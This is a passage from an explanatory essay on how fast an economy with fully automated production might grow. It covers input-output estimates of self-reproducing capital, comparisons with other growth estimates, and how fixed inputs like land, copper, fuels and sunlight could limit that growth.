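In Korinek and Suh's simulations, capital earned a net 0.40 a year. This is close to Binder's 0.45 with plant used at current levels, and well below the 0.59 at emergency levels. Korinek and Suh's assumption about machines therefore looks moderate, although Binder's figures apply to an economy that has already specialised in capital goods. In that economy, machinery makes up 17 percent of output instead of 1 percent, and construction 20 percent instead of 5. Robots account for 1.4 percent and data centres for 0.5.

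The result does not seem specific to the United States. Binder repeats the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries with coarser data. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, where the statistics are distorted, the rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. The assumption about wear matters a little more at high speeds. If machines that run day and night wear out faster, in proportion to their output, the emergency rate falls by about 2.5 percentage points and the round-the-clock rate by about 9.

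The present economy grows much more slowly than such productive factories would allow because little of its output goes toward expanding its capital stock. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, a shorter account of the same work, points out that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and that most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. An economy that could build workers for its extra factories would have reason to reinvest far more.

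### The first doubling takes longer

These rates describe an economy that already has the ideal mix of industries. Compared with that mix, the United States has far too many shops, offices and homes, and far too few machine-tool plants. In the second part of the series, Binder asks how long it would take to convert the economy, using a coarser version of the tables that has 71 industries. In the model, a planner decides what to build at every moment, limited by existing capacity, and must keep consumption at or above its present level.

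As in the two-good example, different industries expand at very different speeds. Machinery and metals double within months because the economy makes little of either today and can redirect resources to them. Electricity and other utilities grow more slowly because they are already a large part of the economy and take a great deal of capital to expand. Since every industry uses energy, Binder treats utilities as the best single measure of progress.

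With emergency use of plant, no delays and no growth in consumption, utilities output doubles in 2.4 years and reaches eight times its present level in 4.9 years. If people invest half of output and new capital takes half a year to come into service, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3. Even with 30 percent of output invested and delays of a year, the first doubling takes less than seven years. In Binder's summary of the central case, electricity doubles in four years and doubles again in two more, while the number of robots rises from near zero to tens of millions within a few years.

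A small initial investment delays rapid growth by some years but does not lower the rate that eventually follows. In a simplified version of the model, investors divert a constant share of today's output to a separate, self-reproducing robot sector. Total output doubles in about five years if that share is 13 percent, roughly what the US now invests in physical capital, and in about twelve years if it is 0.1 percent. With the smaller share, the robot sector starts 130 times smaller, but seven doublings increase its size 128-fold.

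These timetables assume that capable robots and the AI to run them exist from the start, and that investors immediately know what to build. Binder accepts that learning to build automated plants could add time at the beginning. But an economy close to AGI would probably have built many more data centres and robots than the 2017 tables show.

### Designing for speed

Today's production methods suit a world in which workers are expensive and capital is cheap to finance. The third part of the series lets industries switch to other methods, but only ones that exist now or have existed before. The largest certain saving is on things that serve human employees. An automated mine needs no canteen, its trucks need no cabs, and its owner needs far less office space. Under more detailed assumptions about delays, and with the shortest delays Binder considers achievable, these savings raise the maximum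 rate from 0.68 to 0.88.

Another change is to build less durable equipment. A machine that lasts 30 years is a sensible purchase when output grows by 2 percent a year. If output doubles every year, the machine is a negligible part of the capital stock for nearly all of its life, so a cheaper machine that lasts three years would be better. Binder also lets ordinary plants catch up part of the way with the best ones, and lets every industry use more robot labour and less specialised equipment. Together, these changes give rates of about 1.3 to 1.4.

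Older American methods are faster still in some industries. The free-labour von Neumann rate of the US economy has more than halved since 1947 because firms replaced workers with machinery. This raised output per worker, but it also raised the capital needed for each unit of output, and only the capital requirement matters for self-reproduction. When Binder lets each of 97 comparable goods use the cheapest of its recipes from five years between 1947 and 2017, and adds most of the other changes, the rate reaches 1.7 to 1.8 a year. His central range overall is 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

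The upper part of that range is less certain. Machinery, unlike a tonne of aluminum, can only be compared across decades by using price indexes, and nobody knows how cheaply engineers could build equipment meant to last only a few years. Delays also reduce how much each further improvement raises growth. In a one-good economy where new capital takes six months to come into service, doubling the output of each machine from 1 to 2 a year raises the annual growth rate from 0.70 to 1.13, or about 60 percent, whereas without the delay the growth rate would double.

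In an economy that runs on present-day solar panels, electricity generation is the slowest industry to reproduce itself. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates how long each industry takes to produce enough to replace the capital it uses, both directly and through its suppliers. Electricity generation takes 1.6 years. Most of a panel's material is there to help it survive 25 years outdoors. Binder sketches a thin plastic alternative that would last one year, together with the cables, batteries and factories it would require, and estimates that such a system could double in ten days to a month.

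Binder developed that design with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and it depends on a type of solar cell that nobody has yet deployed at scale. Even if the design worked as planned, it would remove one limit on growth but wouldn't show that chip plants and robot factories could expand as quickly.

### Two other estimates

Robin Hanson reached broadly similar conclusions in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), using a standard growth model in which computers gradually take over human jobs and the price of computing keeps falling as fast as it had in previous decades. In this model, growth rates rise by a factor of ten or more. A tenfold increase from 4 percent would be 40 percent a year, which doubles output in about two years. Hanson assumes rapid technical progress in computers and says little about what factories physically need, whereas Binder holds technology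 fixed and accounts for physical inputs such as steel.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note from a think tank that studies the consequences of advanced AI, estimates an initial doubling time of about a year. It assumes today's physical technology, but with abundant AI to control the robots and manage the factories. The estimate uses two shortcuts instead of input-output tables.

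One method compares the annual output of American manufacturers with the capital they use. Their value added in 2022 was about half the value of their physical capital, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Forethought assumes that running factories day and night would more than make up for the cost of labour, and that better management by AI could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. This method covers only manufacturing. The power stations and mines that supply it would have to multiply as well, and power stations need much more capital for each unit of output.

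The other shortcut is to estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to earn its own price. A $100,000 robot that did $240,000 of work a year would take five months. But a robot's price today includes only a small share of the factory's cost, because the factory will keep producing robots for a decade. For the number of robots to double within a year, most of the factories would have to be new, and each robot would have to cover a much larger share of their cost. Forethought therefore lengthens the estimate to one to two years, then shortens it to about one year because AI would replace the human designers and managers whose pay is part of today's price.

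The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two calculations share a source of data and an idea. Forethought thanks Binder for suggesting the comparison of manufacturers' output with their capital. Binder's series also includes the supply chain, but this leaves the answer roughly the same.

Forethought differs more over what happens next, because it expects robots to become cheaper as factories make more of them. Judging by other industries, it expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. Suppose it takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each. The next three would take 18 months in total, the three after that nine months, and infinitely many doublings would fit into six years. That is impossible, so something must stop this hyperbolic growth. Forethought suggests a limit of days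 or weeks per doubling, by analogy with fruit flies, which can double their numbers in days, and rats, which can do so in about six weeks. The analogy may show what is chemically possible, but robots, unlike animals, need chip factories to reproduce.

### Chips, robot prices and hidden shortages

Readers of Binder's series questioned whether the supply of advanced chips could double every year. The most advanced chips require lithography machines that are very hard to make, and chip plants take years to build. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, that firms can allow for long lead times by building more capacity in advance, and that plants for less advanced chips may be easier to build in large numbers. He acknowledged that he had not studied the industry in detail.

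The reply works better for an economy that is already growing fast than for one just starting to. At a growth rate of 0.6, output rises 20-fold in five years. If everything in a data centre took five years to supply, builders would have to begin work on 20 times the capacity that current needs justify. Data centres would then take up roughly a tenth of output instead of 0.5 percent, which would slow growth without stopping it. At the start of the boom, however, nobody will have placed orders five years earlier, so the rest of the economy may have to wait.

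The effect of robot prices is easier to test. Humanoid robots now cost up to a few hundred thousand dollars, so Binder repeats the calculation with robot bodies that cost $300,000 and AI that needs ten times as much computing. According to the shorter account, even a tenfold rise in costs would not change the growth rate significantly, but this understates the effect. In Binder's own results, before allowing for mining costs or delays, the growth rate at emergency use drops from 0.79 to 0.46 per year. The doubling time rises from under 11 months to 18, which is still extremely fast by historical standards. A tenfold increase in computing may be too small a test, since Carlsmith's plausible range for the amount required spans four orders of magnitude. Binder agrees that a thousandfold higher requirement could slow growth considerably, but expects the cost of running AI to fall too quickly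 for the problem to last.

Industry averages could still conceal a scarce component. Binder has detailed figures for what each of the 398 industries buys, but the figures for how much capital they hold cover only about 70 broader groups. A specialised part could be essential to every robot yet barely show up in such data. Averaging alone does not seem to inflate the results, since the US free-labour rate is 0.54 with 45 industries and 0.61 with the detailed tables. If the part is merely expensive, finding it would change little, because a tiny cost is still small after a tenfold increase. The result would change a great deal if nobody could expand the part's supply at any price. The input-output method cannot detect such a limit, because it assumes that every industry can grow in proportion to its inputs.

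### Why the result is conditional

Every rate in the table assumes that machines can do all the work of making more machines. Binder's calculation shows what would follow from that assumption, but he does not think AI systems in 2026 are close to meeting it, and he reports failing to automate his own job. Vasco Grilo, who shared an interview with Binder on an online forum, thinks the analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is (*How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, 2026).

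An economist who accepts full automation but expects growth of 3 percent has to explain what would hold back factories that can reproduce within a year or two. The cause might be a resource that the tables leave out, a political decision, or a lack of buyers, but low productivity of capital no longer seems a plausible one.

The condition also requires full automation only in the core of the economy that produces capital goods, as in Rebelo's model. Here that core consists of mining, metalworking, construction, power supply and chip-making, along with the engineering and management they require.

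Binder argues that production could grow a great deal even if machines could not do every task. If people still had to perform one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. At a growth rate of 0.59 per year, this would take about five years. The argument assumes that the displaced workers can learn the remaining task, which is doubtful if it is maintaining lithography machines. Engineers would also have only those five years to automate the task before the number of people again limited how fast the economy could grow.

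## What one remaining fixed factor does to growth

Binder's method assumes that every industry can grow in proportion to its inputs. Suppose instead that machines do all the work but production still needs one input that nobody can make more of. The examples below use land, but the same reasoning applies to a rare mineral or a small group of people with a skill that machines lack. If restaurants and theatres were the only industries that needed land, machines could multiply without it, as in Rebelo's two-sector economy. The harder case is when building machines also takes land.

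Here M is land, so the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily machines can replace land rather than workers. For example, a taller factory uses more steel and less land to produce the same output.

### Three cases

The table starts from an economy in which 100 machines and a fixed area of land make 100 units of output, and landowners receive 5 percent of income. Technology is constant. Each cell shows output, with land's share of income in brackets.

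| Machines | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 (5%) | 100 (5%) | 100 (5%) |
| 1,000 | 690 (34%) | 891 (5%) | 933 (1.6%) |
| 10,000 | 1,681 (84%) | 7,943 (5%) | 9,120 (0.5%) |
| 100,000 | 1,963 (98%) | 70,800 (5%) | 90,600 (0.2%) |

If σ is 2, output per machine falls by about a tenth and soon levels off, while land's share of income shrinks towards zero. In an AK economy where each machine makes 0.5 units a year, people invest 30 percent of output and 10 percent of machines wear out each year, this fall in output per machine would lower growth from 5 percent to 3.5 percent. Land starts with only a twentieth of income. Labour started with two-thirds, and machines could do little without it, so an elasticity of 2 was too low to sustain growth when labour was the scarce input.

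Output per machine falls further when the elasticity is barely above 1. At σ = 1.1, it eventually falls to 57 percent of its starting level, which in the same example is too little to replace worn-out machines. Growth then needs some technical progress to continue, but once progress has raised output per machine far enough, the economy behaves like an AK economy again.

If σ is 0.5, output never passes 2,000 units however many machines there are, and almost all income goes to landowners. Trammell and Korinek find the same outcome for any production process that depends on a fixed resource with few substitutes. Output can then rise only as fast as technology raises the amount a given area of land can support. If that amount rises by 1.33 percent a year, long-run growth is 1.33 percent, no matter how much people save or how quickly factories can copy themselves. Inventors would have good reason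 to work on saving land, just as scarce labour has led them to work on saving labour.

Cobb-Douglas lies between these cases. Each tenfold increase in machines raises output 8.9-fold, so output can grow without limit, but output per machine keeps falling toward zero. Trammell and Korinek focus on this case as a compromise. They think a hard limit on resources is unlikely to bind in the foreseeable future, but that it is optimistic to assume resources will not slow growth at all.

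### The multiplier after automation

With σ = 1, the automated economy has Solow's production function, Y = A × K^α × M^(1−α), with land in place of labour. Long-run growth is again g_A / (1−α), but α is much larger. Suppose that before automation the owners of machines receive 33 percent of income, workers 62 percent and landowners 5 percent. Once machines do all the work, their owners also receive the workers' share, so α rises from 0.33 to 0.95 and the multiplier on g_A, 1/(1−α), rises from 1.5 to 20.

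The table applies the formula to technology that improves by 1.33 percent a year. Growth rates are continuously compounded, as in Binder's calculations.

| Share of the fixed factor | Multiplier | Long-run growth | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% (before automation) | 1.5 | 2% | 35 years |
| 20% | 5 | 6.7% | 10 years |
| 10% | 10 | 13.3% | 5 years |
| 5% | 20 | 26.7% | 2.6 years |

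The difference between the top and bottom rows doesn't require faster invention. When the fixed factor's share is 5 percent, each round of reinvestment passes on 95 percent of the previous gain instead of a third, so the series that gave Solow's multiplier of 1.5 now adds up to 20.

The output of a single machine also shows where growth settles. Technology raises that output by 1.33 percent a year, while crowding more machines onto the same land lowers it by 0.05 percent for every 1 percent increase in their number. As long as the number of machines grows by less than 26.7 percent a year, technology has the larger effect, so output per machine rises and growth speeds up. At 26.7 percent, crowding lowers output per machine by 1.33 percent a year, which cancels the gain from technology, and growth stops accelerating.

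When the fixed factor's share is this small, small errors in estimating it have a large effect on predicted growth. If the true share is 6 percent instead of 5, long-run growth is 22 percent instead of 27. If there are several fixed factors, their shares add up, so land with a share of 5 percent and minerals with a share of 3 percent would together leave a multiplier of 12.5.

The calculation also assumes that technology keeps raising the productivity of the whole economy at the old pace. But much past progress has made workers more effective, and that kind of progress would no longer help. Trammell and Korinek compare two versions of a model in which machines serve either as equipment or as robots. If technology improves both, every 1 percent of annual progress yields 19 percent growth when land's share of the economy is 5 percent. If it improves only equipment, and equipment's share is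 a third, the same progress yields less than 7 percent.

The tenfold acceleration Hanson derived comes from a model with a much larger fixed share. Hanson gives labour an exponent of 0.25, computers 0.02 and all other capital 0.5. These add up to 0.77, and the missing 0.23 acts like the share of a fixed factor. Hanson deliberately keeps the sum below one so that growth can settle at a steady rate.

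Machines that can do human work raise growth in Hanson's model from 4.3 percent a year to 45 percent. The multiplier only doubles, from 2.1 to 4.3, but the sum it multiplies rises fivefold, from 2.1 percent a year to 10.4 percent. Before the change, that sum includes general technology, population growth and cheaper computers; afterwards it includes only technology and computers. It rises because computers take over labour's exponent, which increases their own from 0.02 to 0.27. Hanson assumes that the price of computers halves every two years, and this rapid progress now affects more than a quarter of production instead of a fiftieth.

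### How technology and fixed factors interact

The next table shows what eventually happens to the growth rate of output under three paths for technology.

| Technology | No fixed factor | Cobb-Douglas fixed factor |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Growth is constant | Growth fades to zero |
| Rises at a steady rate | Growth keeps rising | Growth is constant |
| Rises at an increasing rate | Growth rises even faster | Growth keeps rising |

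The middle column describes the AK economy when its machines are productive enough for it to grow. If production also needs land, steady technological progress is just enough to keep growth constant, and growth can keep accelerating only if progress speeds up.

The case for faster growth after AGI therefore rests on both replacing labour and accelerating technology. Replacing labour would be enough to keep growth rising if no fixed factor remained. If land or some other input remains fixed, replacing labour can still raise growth from 2 percent to 27 percent, but growth then stops rising unless technology also accelerates. With a land share of 5 percent, doubling the rate of technical progress would eventually raise growth from 27 percent to 53 percent.

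Trammell and Korinek call the difference between the two columns a technicality when α is close to 1. That is fair for most practical purposes, because an economy that doubles every 2.6 years would be unlike anything in history whether or not its growth rate was still rising. The difference matters more if the fixed share is 20 percent, because growth then levels off at 6.7 percent, a rate that several Asian economies have sustained while catching up with richer ones.

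Technology may also improve faster as the economy grows, since a larger economy can pay for more research. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that, with this feedback, growth could accelerate even if fixed factors had a combined share of nearly a third.

### Stagnation when technology stands still

Korinek and Suh's simulations of AGI ended with growth of 18 percent a year, even though technology, A, never improved. They also extend the model by adding a fixed factor, M (for minerals or matter), in Cobb-Douglas form. This puts the economy in the top right-hand cell of the table, and growth ends.

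It ends because households lose their reason to save. In the version without a fixed factor, the net return on capital stays at 40 percent a year however much capital there is. With one, each additional machine lowers the return on all of them. Households stop adding machines when the return only just makes up for wear and impatience, that is, when

α × Y/K = ρ + δ

With Korinek and Suh's values for impatience (ρ = 0.04) and depreciation (δ = 0.1), the right-hand side is 0.14. The net return has then fallen to 4 percent, and capital and output stay where they are. (The formula leaves out human workers, who by this stage add almost nothing.)

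The fixed factor also affects wages. In Korinek and Suh's original model, wages can rise for ever if enough tasks remain that only people can do, but in the extension they cannot. Automation continues after households stop adding to the stock of machines, so that stock has to cover more and more tasks. Eventually it pays to put people back on tasks that machines could also do, and from then on a worker earns no more than a machine. In a simulation where M has a share of 10 percent and machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, wages peak after about 10 years and labour is no longer scarce after 25.

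The economy stagnates in this model only if technology is constant. If A rose at any steady rate, the next row of the table would apply and the economy would keep growing. But the result contradicts the common argument that self-replicating machines guarantee endless growth without further inventions.

### How long before the limit matters

An economy can grow for a long time before a small fixed share slows it much. With a share of 5 percent, output per machine is proportional to K^(−0.05), so a hundredfold increase in machines lowers it by only 21 percent (100^(−0.05) ≈ 0.79). With a share of 10 percent the fall is 37 percent, and with 20 percent it is 60 percent.

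Growth falls more than these figures suggest, because depreciation does not fall along with output per machine. If each machine makes 21 percent less and people save the same share, growth falls from 18 to 12 percent a year in the economy that invests 56 percent of its output. In an economy that starts at 5 percent growth and invests 30 percent of output, the same loss cuts growth to 1.9 percent. Technical progress of 1.33 percent a year would make up for the loss in about 17 years.

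An economy can take more than a century to reach its long-run growth rate. The economy described earlier invests 30 percent of output, loses 10 percent of its machines each year and starts with 0.5 units of output per machine. Technology improves by 1.33 percent a year and land's share is 5 percent, so growth should eventually reach 26.7 percent. It starts at 6 percent and rises to about 14 percent after 50 years and 20 percent after 100. By then output would be more than 800,000 times its original level, so some other limit would almost certainly have slowed growth already.

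An economy that begins above its long-run growth rate slows down just as gradually. One of Binder's estimates, which assumes that plants are in emergency use and people consume part of output, was a growth rate of 0.32 a year. At that rate, crowding on the land would lower output per machine by 1.6 percent a year, while technology would raise it by 1.33 percent. Output per machine would therefore fall by about a quarter of a percent a year, which would be hard to notice for decades.

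For the first few decades after automation, growth depends far more on the productivity of machines and the saving rate than on land. The multiplier of 20 indicates which way growth will drift, but 27 percent is not a forecast for the years just after AGI.

These reassuring calculations all use Cobb-Douglas. The next table shows how much an economy with constant technology would expand before households stopped adding machines, for different values of σ. Land's share starts at 5 percent, each machine initially makes 0.5 units a year, and impatience and depreciation are the same as in Korinek and Suh's model.

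| σ between machines and land | Increase in machines before growth stops | Increase in output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4-fold | 3-fold |
| 0.5 | 18-fold | 10-fold |
| 0.7 | 210-fold | 90-fold |
| 0.9 | 100,000-fold | 34,000-fold |
| 1 | 41 billion-fold | 12 billion-fold |

No production function estimated from today's economy could remain accurate over a range as large as the bottom row's, so that row shouldn't be taken literally. But it does show that assuming Cobb-Douglas with a small share for the fixed factor is, in practice, close to assuming no limit. With an elasticity of 0.3, growth would stop after output had only tripled, even though landowners started with the same 5 percent of income. In every row, improving technology would let the economy grow past these points, but only slowly for low values of σ.

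A hard limit on output may not prevent very fast growth before the economy reaches it. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that resources must eventually stop output from rising, but ask whether this would happen soon enough to prevent growth of 30 percent a year. They estimate that energy and land leave room for output to expand at least a hundredfold, enough for almost 18 years of growth at that rate. They conclude that resource limits are unlikely to block explosive growth, though they concede that it might be brief. Trammell and Korinek take a similar view of growth models in general. They hold that exponential growth cannot physically continue forever, so the important question is how long an economy could follow such a path before reaching limits that have not constrained it recently.

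### Why a small share today may not stay small

The multiplier of 20 depends on land's share of income staying at 5 percent as machines multiply. The Cobb-Douglas function holds that share constant by assumption. In the σ = 0.5 column of the section's opening table, land's share also starts at 5 percent, but it rises to a third with ten times as many machines and to 84 percent with a hundred times as many.

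A factor's share of income depends on its price as well as its quantity, so an essential input can have a small share simply because it is still plentiful and therefore cheap. Perfect complements are the extreme case. Suppose every robot factory needs exactly one site, and a country has 1,000 sites and 50 factories. With 950 sites empty, competition among owners pushes rents, and therefore the sites' share of income, close to zero. Both stay there until the thousandth factory opens. After that, another factory is worth nothing without a new site, so a new site is worth all the output it would make possible. Income statistics from earlier years would not have indicated that this change was coming.

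In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell writes that natural resources receive roughly 5 percent of world income today, and that this share may not rise for a long time. But if solar panels and robot factories eventually cover the planet, Trammell expects the share to approach 100 percent.

A share that has been stable for decades is better evidence than a single year's figure, but it does not show that σ is 1. Technology can also keep a complement's share stable, as it did for labour during most of the last century. Better seeds, thinner cans and more efficient engines may have raised resource efficiency just fast enough to match economic growth of a few percent a year.

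That balance would be much harder to maintain if the economy grew by 27 percent a year, because resource-saving technology would have to improve about ten times as fast as it has needed to so far. AI researchers might achieve that, but the past stability of land's share doesn't imply that they would. If σ were 0.5 and the number of machines grew 20 percent a year faster than land-saving technology improved, land's share would rise from 5 percent to 34 percent in about 12 years. A multiplier calculated from the new share would be 3 instead of 20.

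## Land, energy, minerals and chips as possible limits

Once machines do all the work, land, energy, minerals and chips might limit growth instead of labor. How much they limit it depends largely on whether more investment can increase their supply.

### Fixed inputs and slow inputs

The Earth's land area, the sunlight that reaches the planet and the copper in its crust are fixed factors in the strict sense, because investment cannot increase them. Chip factories, power stations and grid connections take years to build, but they are reproducible capital because an economy can keep building more of them.

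Suppose new power stations take four years to build, and demand for electricity, after years of little change, starts to grow by 30 percent a year. Supply cannot respond in the first four years because nobody ordered stations in advance. Electricity becomes expensive, so power companies order more stations, and from the fifth year supply also grows by 30 percent a year. The economy reaches each level of output about four years late, and unfinished stations tie up some capital, but the delay does not put a ceiling on output. Land could, because its supply stays fixed however expensive it becomes.

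An input that expands slowly would limit growth for longer if more spending could not speed it up. If every unit of output needed the same amount of electricity and the grid could never grow by more than 2 percent a year, output could not grow faster than that either. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) instead assumes that AI systems could help scale up power and chip production, which would allow further doublings of computing until natural resources became scarce.

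### What resources earn and how easily other inputs replace them

*The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size* (Eden and Kuruc, 2024) estimates that natural resources account for less than 5 percent of world income, and about 3 percent in recent data. The estimate covers fossil fuels, minerals, timber, cropland and pasture, but not the land under cities. Sunlight adds nothing to it directly because nobody pays for it.

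Natural resources' share of income has shown no trend since 1970, although world population doubled and capital grew even faster than the workforce. Use of farmland, timber, fresh water and fossil fuels grew more slowly than either. If resources were strong complements of capital and labour, their growing scarcity should have raised their share. It did not, so Eden and Kuruc infer that the long-run elasticity of substitution, σ, is close to 1.

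This inference assumes that technology has made all inputs more productive at the same pace. Eden and Kuruc also cite 2021 work by John Hassler, Per Krusell and Conny Olovsson, who find that resources are strong complements over short periods but that resource-saving technology can keep their share flat. When fuel prices double, a truck owner can do little except drive less. Over 20 years, manufacturers can design more efficient trucks and owners can replace their old ones.

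Replacement would happen sooner in a fast-growing economy. If the stock of machines doubles every year, at least seven-eighths of it is less than three years old, so a better design spreads quickly. But if the invention of better designs doesn't speed up too, the low short-run elasticity will matter more than it does today.

Eden and Kuruc calculate how low σ would have to be for the resource share to reach 30 percent, the level at which their conclusion about population might reverse. The first row of the table is their example. The other rows apply the same formula to the larger changes that an automated economy could bring, assuming an initial resource share of 3 percent and no resource-saving technology.

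| Resources per unit of capital and labour, compared with today | Share reaches 30% if σ is at or below |
|---|---|
| One half | 0.21 |
| One tenth | 0.47 |
| One hundredth | 0.64 |
| One thousandth | 0.72 |

With a share of 30 percent, the multiplier on technical progress would be about 3. The share would reach that level after a doubling of the economy only if the elasticity were as low as 0.21, which is far from anything the past 50 years suggest, so it should stay below 30 percent. If the economy grew a hundredfold, an elasticity of 0.64 would be low enough. That value is easier to believe, and the evidence against it is much weaker. Eden and Kuruc have little confidence in extending their result far beyond historical experience.

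### Copper and other minerals

In an appendix to the input-output study, Binder uses mining data for a more direct test, estimating how much more capital mines would need per tonne of metal if the economy grew to two, five or ten times its present size. Declining ore quality matters most for copper.

Nearly all the copper that people have ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use in buildings, cables and equipment. Doubling the capital stock with present methods would therefore require mining about as much again. Companies dig the richest ore first, so the average grade has fallen from about 2 percent copper in 1900 to 0.5 percent today. Each time the grade halves, companies must process twice as much rock to get the same amount of copper.

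| Size of the economy | Copper mined in total (million tonnes) | Grade of the ore in use | Mining capital per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 800 | 0.5% | 1 |
| Twofold | 1,600 | 0.37% | 1.35 |
| Fivefold | 4,000 | 0.25% | 2 |
| Tenfold | 8,000 | 0.15% | 3.3 |

The last row is doubtful because it requires 7,200 million tonnes of new copper, while the estimates Binder uses put total resources, including undiscovered deposits, at 5,000 to 6,000 million tonnes. Below a grade of about 0.1 percent, copper atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock instead of forming separate mineral grains, and extracting them may take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

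Copper is a fixed factor, and an economy ten times as large might run into limits on its supply, but most uses don't require it. An aluminium cable carries the same current as a copper one if its cross-sectional area is 1.6 times as large, and it weighs half as much. Motors wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times as large as those wound with copper. Aluminium makes up 8 percent of the Earth's crust, so most electrical uses would shift towards it if copper prices rose.

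Binder finds that realistic increases in the cost of mining metals would lower the maximum growth rate only slightly, from 0.79 to about 0.77 a year. A self-reproducing economy consists mostly of steel, and iron ore is so plentiful that even extracting ten times as much would raise the capital needed to mine each tonne by at most 40 percent.

A few minor metals look like tighter limits. The world produces seven or eight tonnes of iridium a year, and one type of electrolyser, a machine that makes hydrogen from water, needs about 400 kilograms per gigawatt, so a year's entire supply would be enough for about 19 gigawatts. Another type of electrolyser uses no iridium. The strongest magnets are made with rare earths, and their substitutes are poorer. Ferrite magnets store roughly a tenth as much magnetic energy. Trammell and Korinek point out that rare earths occur at low concentrations throughout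 the Earth's crust, so they should not limit growth permanently as long as there is enough energy to mine and refine them.

### Fuels, sunlight and waste heat

Oil would run short before copper. Binder estimates that building today's capital stock took about 500 billion barrels, and that doubling the economy would take 700 to 1,000 billion more, including what people burn in the meantime. About 1,500 billion remain. A fivefold economy would need at least 2,500 billion, so it could not rely on oil as today's does. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size. There is enough coal in the ground for growth on this scale, but burning that much of it would be catastrophic for the climate. The economy would therefore have to get most of its energy from sources other than fossil fuels long before it had grown tenfold.

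Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate how long all the energy on Earth could support growing demand. The world uses 633 exajoules (EJ) a year, and about 5.47 million EJ of sunlight arrive in the same time, or 8,650 times as much. If demand grows at a continuous rate r, it equals incoming sunlight after

t = ln(8,650) / r

years. The logarithm is 9.07. Dividing by 0.03 gives 302 years, and dividing by 0.15 gives 60.

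Fuels are stocks rather than yearly flows, so the calculation adds up consumption until it equals the amount in the ground or the sea. At present demand D, a stock R runs out after a time ln(1 + rR/D) / r. The table applies these formulas to Nachtrieb and Smith's resource estimates, assuming that each source alone meets all of the world's demand.

| Source | Energy available (EJ) | Lasts at 3% growth | Lasts at 15% growth |
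|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium in today's reactors | 5,620 | 8 years | 6 years |
| Natural gas | 27,400 | 28 years | 13 years |
| Oil | 33,400 | 32 years | 15 years |
| Coal | 578,000 | 112 years | 33 years |
| Deuterium for nuclear fusion | 15.8 trillion | 681 years | 147 years |
| Sunlight | 5.47 million a year | 302 years | 60 years |

The deuterium in seawater contains over 20 million times as much energy as the other four fuels combined. At 15 percent growth, those four would last 34 years, and deuterium would last only about four times as long. Because growth is exponential, errors in the estimates also hardly matter. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate about four times as much remaining oil as Binder does, but at 15 percent growth a fourfold difference in any stock changes the date it runs out by nine years at most.

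Heat would limit the use of fusion before its fuel ran out. All the energy people use ends up as heat, and energy from fusion or fuels adds to the heat the Earth receives from the Sun. Nachtrieb and Smith find that if energy use grew by 15 percent a year, the planet would reach the boiling point of water after 67 years. Life would become difficult much sooner. After 43 years, the extra heat would equal a tenth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, which by the same physics would warm the planet by roughly 6°C.

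The 15 percent rate is a poor guide to the near future because it measures growth in data centres' electricity use over the past five years, and data centres used only 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024. World energy use has grown by about 2 percent a year since the 1960s. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that if AI's energy use and all other energy use grow at separate rates, solar panels would cover the Earth's land around 2100 and deuterium would run out around 2200.

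Energy use in an automated economy could grow much faster. If it grew at 0.32 a year, as output does in one of Binder's cases, it would equal all incoming sunlight after 28 years.

Nobody could collect all of that sunlight, and estimates of the total differ. Trammell and Korinek count only what reaches the surface and put it at more than 5,000 times present energy use. On that basis, panels that convert a fifth of the light and cover a tenth of the Earth's surface, or about a third of its land, would supply 100 times as much energy as the world uses now. If energy use grew with the economy at 0.32 a year, it would reach that level in about 14 years. Collectors in space could raise the limit enormously, since the Sun emits about two billion times as much energy as the Earth intercepts. The sunlight available on Earth limits how long very fast growth could last, but that limit is too distant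 to prevent such growth from starting.

### How likely are these limits to bind?

Erdil and Besiroglu consider land, energy and capital the most plausible bottlenecks. They estimate that sunlight provides about 1,000 times as much energy as the world now uses. This is more cautious than the other estimates, partly because their figure for current energy use is twice Nachtrieb and Smith's. Land is a tighter limit than energy. Built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so they could expand at most 67-fold. Much of the remaining land is farmland and forest that people would want to keep, although taller buildings would allow more production on the same area.

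They question whether investment in capital could speed up enough. They find that delays would rule out growth of 30 percent a year only if investment adjusted much more slowly than the rest of the economy grew. China sustained growth of about 10 percent while catching up with richer countries and reached about 15 percent at its fastest, so 30 percent would be roughly twice the pace of its best years. China could buy equipment and designs from more advanced economies, which the world as a whole cannot do, but automated factories would also begin by copying existing designs.

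Erdil and Besiroglu also try to allow for bottlenecks that nobody has thought of. Economic growth sped up about thirtyfold after agriculture began, before slower population growth stopped the acceleration. From this single case, they calculate a 40 percent chance that some new bottleneck would appear before growth sped up another tenfold. One case is weak evidence, and after looking at specific resources they settle on a much lower probability.

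### Chip and power shortages in 2026

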